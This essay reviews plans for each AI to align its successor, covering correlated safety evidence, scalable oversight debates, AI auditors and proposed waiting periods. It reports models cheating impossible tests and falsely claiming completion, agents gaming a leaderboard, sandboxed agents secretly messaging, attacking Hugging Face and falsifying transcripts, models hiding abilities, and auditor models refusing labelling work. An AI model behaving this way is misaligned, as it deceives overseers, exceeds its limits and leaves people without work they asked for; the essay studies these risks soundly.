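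Plans to align each AI with the help of the last matter because nobody has a finished alignment method. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises an interview with Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification in 2018. Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out the solution.

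### The case for small handovers

If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, Agent N may be able to do the research needed to align Agent N+1. The supply of research labour also grows, since each agent can do more of the work than the one before.

The plan also gives evidence time to build up before each handover. In Backdoor Code, a Guard had to judge a single program, whereas a safety assessment can combine honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive. If each study had only a 50% chance of exposing a scheming agent, ten independent studies would all miss it about once in a thousand times. Without this extra evidence, a Guard would need a lead of 1,200 Elo points to fail so rarely.

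Agent N is also supposed to be aligned with the developers by the time it does this work, and the company can refuse any handover if the evidence for it is weak. A refusal causes delay, which is much less harmful than deploying a system the company should have rejected.

### Errors that nobody plants

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent ever schemes, because alignment research is full of tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. Nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as a small model trained to deceive. They then have to judge how far the results apply to Agent N+1, and two experts may disagree about that and both be wrong.

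Other sciences have the same problem but usually recover. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 changed their minds. But the company may discover a false belief about Agent N+1 only after deploying the agent, when the damage may be permanent.

People make such errors too, so the objection depends on why errors in AI research would be harder to find. One reason is that if reviewers reward work that looks right to them, training removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague would not, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Reviewers would also have far more work to read, and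 some of the arguments may eventually be too hard for any person to follow.

Current models already produce misleading work when a task is too hard. According to developers' reports cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch most such errors today. The paper gives no data comparing undetected errors in AI research with those in human research, so its claim that the AI errors will be worse rests on these arguments.

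### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment's conclusion could be far too confident even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each with some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the evidence is strong. But all ten may rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all of them is undermined.

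In an example with invented numbers, the theory that the studies share has a 10% chance of being wrong. Each study exposes a scheming agent half the time if the theory is right, and never if it is wrong. An honest agent passes every study. The table shows the chance that a scheming agent also passes them all.

| Number of studies | Independent studies | Studies that share the theory |
|---|---|---|
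| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 21% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 10.0% |

With one study, the shared theory hardly affects the risk of a miss. With ten, it makes that risk about a hundred times higher than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest, and another ten studies of the same kind would barely reduce it. Suppose the developers initially thought Agent N+1 had a 20% chance of scheming. After ten favourable results, they should put the chance at 1 in 41, but they would put it at 1 in 4,100 if they treated the studies as independent.

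The ten studies are worth an Elo lead of about 380 points, but the developers believe they have a lead of 1,200. They would put the probability that a chain of seven such steps catches a scheming agent every time at 99%. If each step relied on a different theory with its own 10% chance of being wrong, the true figure would be about 48%. If all seven steps relied on the same theory, it would be 89%, because the failures would then occur in the same runs. Correlation between steps therefore makes it more likely that they all succeed, whereas correlation within a step is harmful, as it is in a panel of overseers.

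Shared theories are only one source of the problem. Copies of one agent have the same weights and training, and measurements of shared mistakes suggest that even agents from different companies are far from independent. Human reviewers also share biases. Some dependencies between papers are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that a group of papers can be dependent even when every pair in it is independent. Dependencies can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ignored this possibility would fail at once.

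### Proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues see two broad ways to get agents to do such work reliably, and consider both unfinished. Developers could train agents on related tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing new ones. But to find out whether it does, they would need a way to judge the new tests, which they still lack.

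The alternative is to split a hard judgement into easier ones for people to check. Existing methods of this kind, including debate and recursive reward modelling, assume that the pieces are easy to recombine. But in a safety assessment each piece is a probability, and the pieces are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues want new methods that account for this. They suggest borrowing the networks of conditional probabilities that engineers use to map how pieces of safety evidence depend on one another.

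Using less evidence would make the correlations simpler. An agent could pick out the few most important papers, but then the result would depend entirely on its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose instead that an agent summarize a large body of research in a few new papers. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and its accuracy would measure the quality of the summary. People would then have less to read and could read it closely. But if ten papers shared a mistake, a summary that repeated the mistake could still let the second agent predict their conclusions perfectly.

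Their suggested experiments seem more useful in the short run, because each has a known answer. Agents could continue research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ended, and researchers could compare the agents' results with the people's. Non-experts could use agents to judge work that only experts can assess unaided. One team's agent could also hide errors in a set of papers for a second team to find. This would show which errors get past review, though it would cover only planted errors.

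### Yudkowsky and Irving on whether people can manage it

In August 2026 Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expects that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence. Irving held his hand high, the signal they had agreed on for strong disagreement.

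This dispute is more about the people who run a chain than about its length. Somebody has to establish that Agent 0 is not scheming, and at every later handover recognise a weak assessment and be willing to stop. If no existing institution can do that, better spacing or a different number of steps will not save the chain. If institutions can do it, or could soon learn to, the main question becomes how good the oversight methods are.

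Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky without being confident in present methods. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said that none of the methods in use is certain to work at scale. He said that if developers already had a perfectly aligned superintelligence, it could supervise the training of all its weaker predecessors, and that would probably go fine. But developers have to work in the opposite order, with weaker models guiding stronger ones, and he said nobody knows whether that works.

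Irving's main worry is a sudden change around human level. All the evidence that current models behave tolerably comes from training in which people could mostly judge the work. Apart from the slopes of the two lines, the 2025 formula treats 100 points of general Elo as the same distance at every level. If Irving is right, the 100 points that take a system past its human reviewers could be much more dangerous than the 100 before, and a small gap would offer little protection there.

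Irving gave an example from experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI. Two people argued about the answer to a physics problem before a judge who had not seen the material. One winning strategy was to give an argument for a false answer that was so long and complicated that neither debater could find the flaw. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and lost. Irving thinks the same problem could affect any method of scalable oversight, and knows of no good solution. In a chain, a Guard can therefore lose to a Houdini that doesn't know its answer is wrong.

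He also described two ways a series of models might develop. If the early models are close enough to good behaviour, each may correct the next and the errors shrink. If they start too far away, or the training method is wrong, each generation may exploit its overseer a little more than the last. Leike and colleagues raised this question in 2018, and Irving regards both outcomes as possible.

### What automated researchers have achieved

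In 2026 Anthropic had its Claude models do alignment research, starting with weak-to-strong training. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap between a small teacher model and a larger student. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, each copy had its own workspace, a forum shared with the others, and access to a server that scored its results. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents had recovered 97% of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

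That is an impressive result on a problem where progress can be scored. The Decoder also reported that the gains disappeared in production. Bowkis and colleagues predict this kind of failure when a measure is used in place of the real goal.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) went on to study ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's rules. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 trained models to reduce one fault at a time, and advice from experienced human researchers did not improve the agents' results. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 took over part of training an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model came close to the released version's scores on the ten faults with about 2,400 training examples. Published training recipes for open models use at least a hundred times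 as many.

In this trial, one AI system did help to align another, but the plan also requires Agent N to help show that Agent N+1 is safe, and the trial used existing benchmarks for that. The paper states that its finding does not directly apply to overall alignment, and in a summary of the work Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". The results are good evidence that agents can repair faults that people know how to measure, but do not show how well agents would repair faults that nobody has thought to test for.

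Scores can also mislead when agents know what earns them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested how well AI monitors find cheating by agents that do machine-learning research, and every monitor missed many cases. It also describes a public leaderboard for agents that train models, where some agents built training data around the hidden test questions and others submitted an already trained model instead of training the one they were supposed to start from. The organisers had to audit the leaderboard again. Agents that took such shortcuts in alignment research would produce the convincing but wrong results that Bowkis and colleagues fear, even if they didn't intend sabotage.

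### AI agents that read other agents' records

An investigation in August 2026 came close to a real step of oversight. In July, OpenAI had run a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited outside researchers to find out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

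Nobody could read that much, so the three delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". The agents used about $400,000 in computing credits. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) highlights METR's warnings about these readers. One reader, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators had no protection against readers that might deceive them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models OpenAI had used in the hacking test. Reader and subject were therefore close in capability, as a chain requires, but they were also likely to share blind spots.

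The readers depended on records that the other agents had tried to falsify. Some had learned to make it look as if they had run a different command. METR found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In the 2025 games, the Guard always sees an accurate transcript or the actual program, so the measured success rates do not account for this risk.

The investigators corrected one mistake by going back. They first took the word "PHASEONE" in the messages to mean a stage of a project. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the other agents' work. They made that visit because OpenAI offered them more data and more time. A company that had to approve a new model by a fixed date might not go back. METR's task was also easier than a step in a chain in one respect, because everyone already knew that the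 agents had misbehaved.

Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. At a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all attempts to cheat on a task and about 80% of cases in which a model hid its abilities. Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts and a model hides its abilities in 100 of them. The auditor would catch 80 of those, miss 20 and flag 495 innocent transcripts. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but unsuitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case. A Guard could therefore do well against a system that misbehaves often but badly against one that hides a single serious flaw.

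Hall and Thompson also wanted to try two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, as auditors, but both refused to label the transcripts. They suspect that a different prompt would have solved this. No formula for chains includes this kind of failure, but each new system has to take over as overseer, so a chain breaks if a more capable system refuses the work, just as it does if the system does the work badly.

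### Whether waiting makes the steps smaller

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November he followed it with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline for legislation that lists five principles. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. According to Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, the proposal is that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained frontier model for its own AI research.

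The wait can change the gap between Agent N+1 and the next model, but not the gap between Agent N and Agent N+1, because both of those already exist when it begins. The next gap equals the speed of progress multiplied by the time between models. Suppose a company gains 360 points of general Elo a year and releases a new model every six months, so that each step covers 180 points. If a waiting rule slows progress to 240 points a year, each step shrinks to 120 points if the company keeps its six-month schedule, but remains 180 points if it releases a model every nine months instead.

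A fixed wait for every model gives companies a reason to take larger steps. In the worked example with a general gap of 1200, a chain of seven steps succeeds 83% of the time and a chain of three steps 75%. A 60-day wait at each step adds 420 days to the longer chain and 180 to the shorter one. A company in a race might well accept the lower chance of success to save 240 days.

Waiting mainly gives developers time, and its value depends on how they use it. If 60 days of further testing raised every Guard's Elo rating by 50 points, the seven-step chain would succeed 87% of the time instead of 83%. A study that tested the doubtful theory itself could help a lot, but more studies that assume the theory is true would add almost nothing.

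Anthropic has promised a shorter version for itself. It says that for 14 days it will not use a new frontier model for research that improves the capabilities of future models. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes this pledge and criticises it as far too weak. The pledge's wording does not cover alignment research, which is the work that Agent N hands over to Agent N+1 in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, so the pledge would not delay that handover.

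Gould and Bostock added the proposed wait to a published model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is short because research continues with the previous AI, which is only slightly less capable. A chain needs small capability gaps so that each system can oversee the next, but small gaps also make a wait less effective at slowing progress.

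Critics doubt that a delay of a few months would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, even after allowing for companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI.

A rule could also limit the size of the step directly, for example by forbidding a company to use a model for research if it beats the last approved one by more than a set margin. The company would then have to train and assess an intermediate model first. Such a rule would need a measure of capability that developers could not easily game, so votes on Chatbot Arena would be a poor choice.
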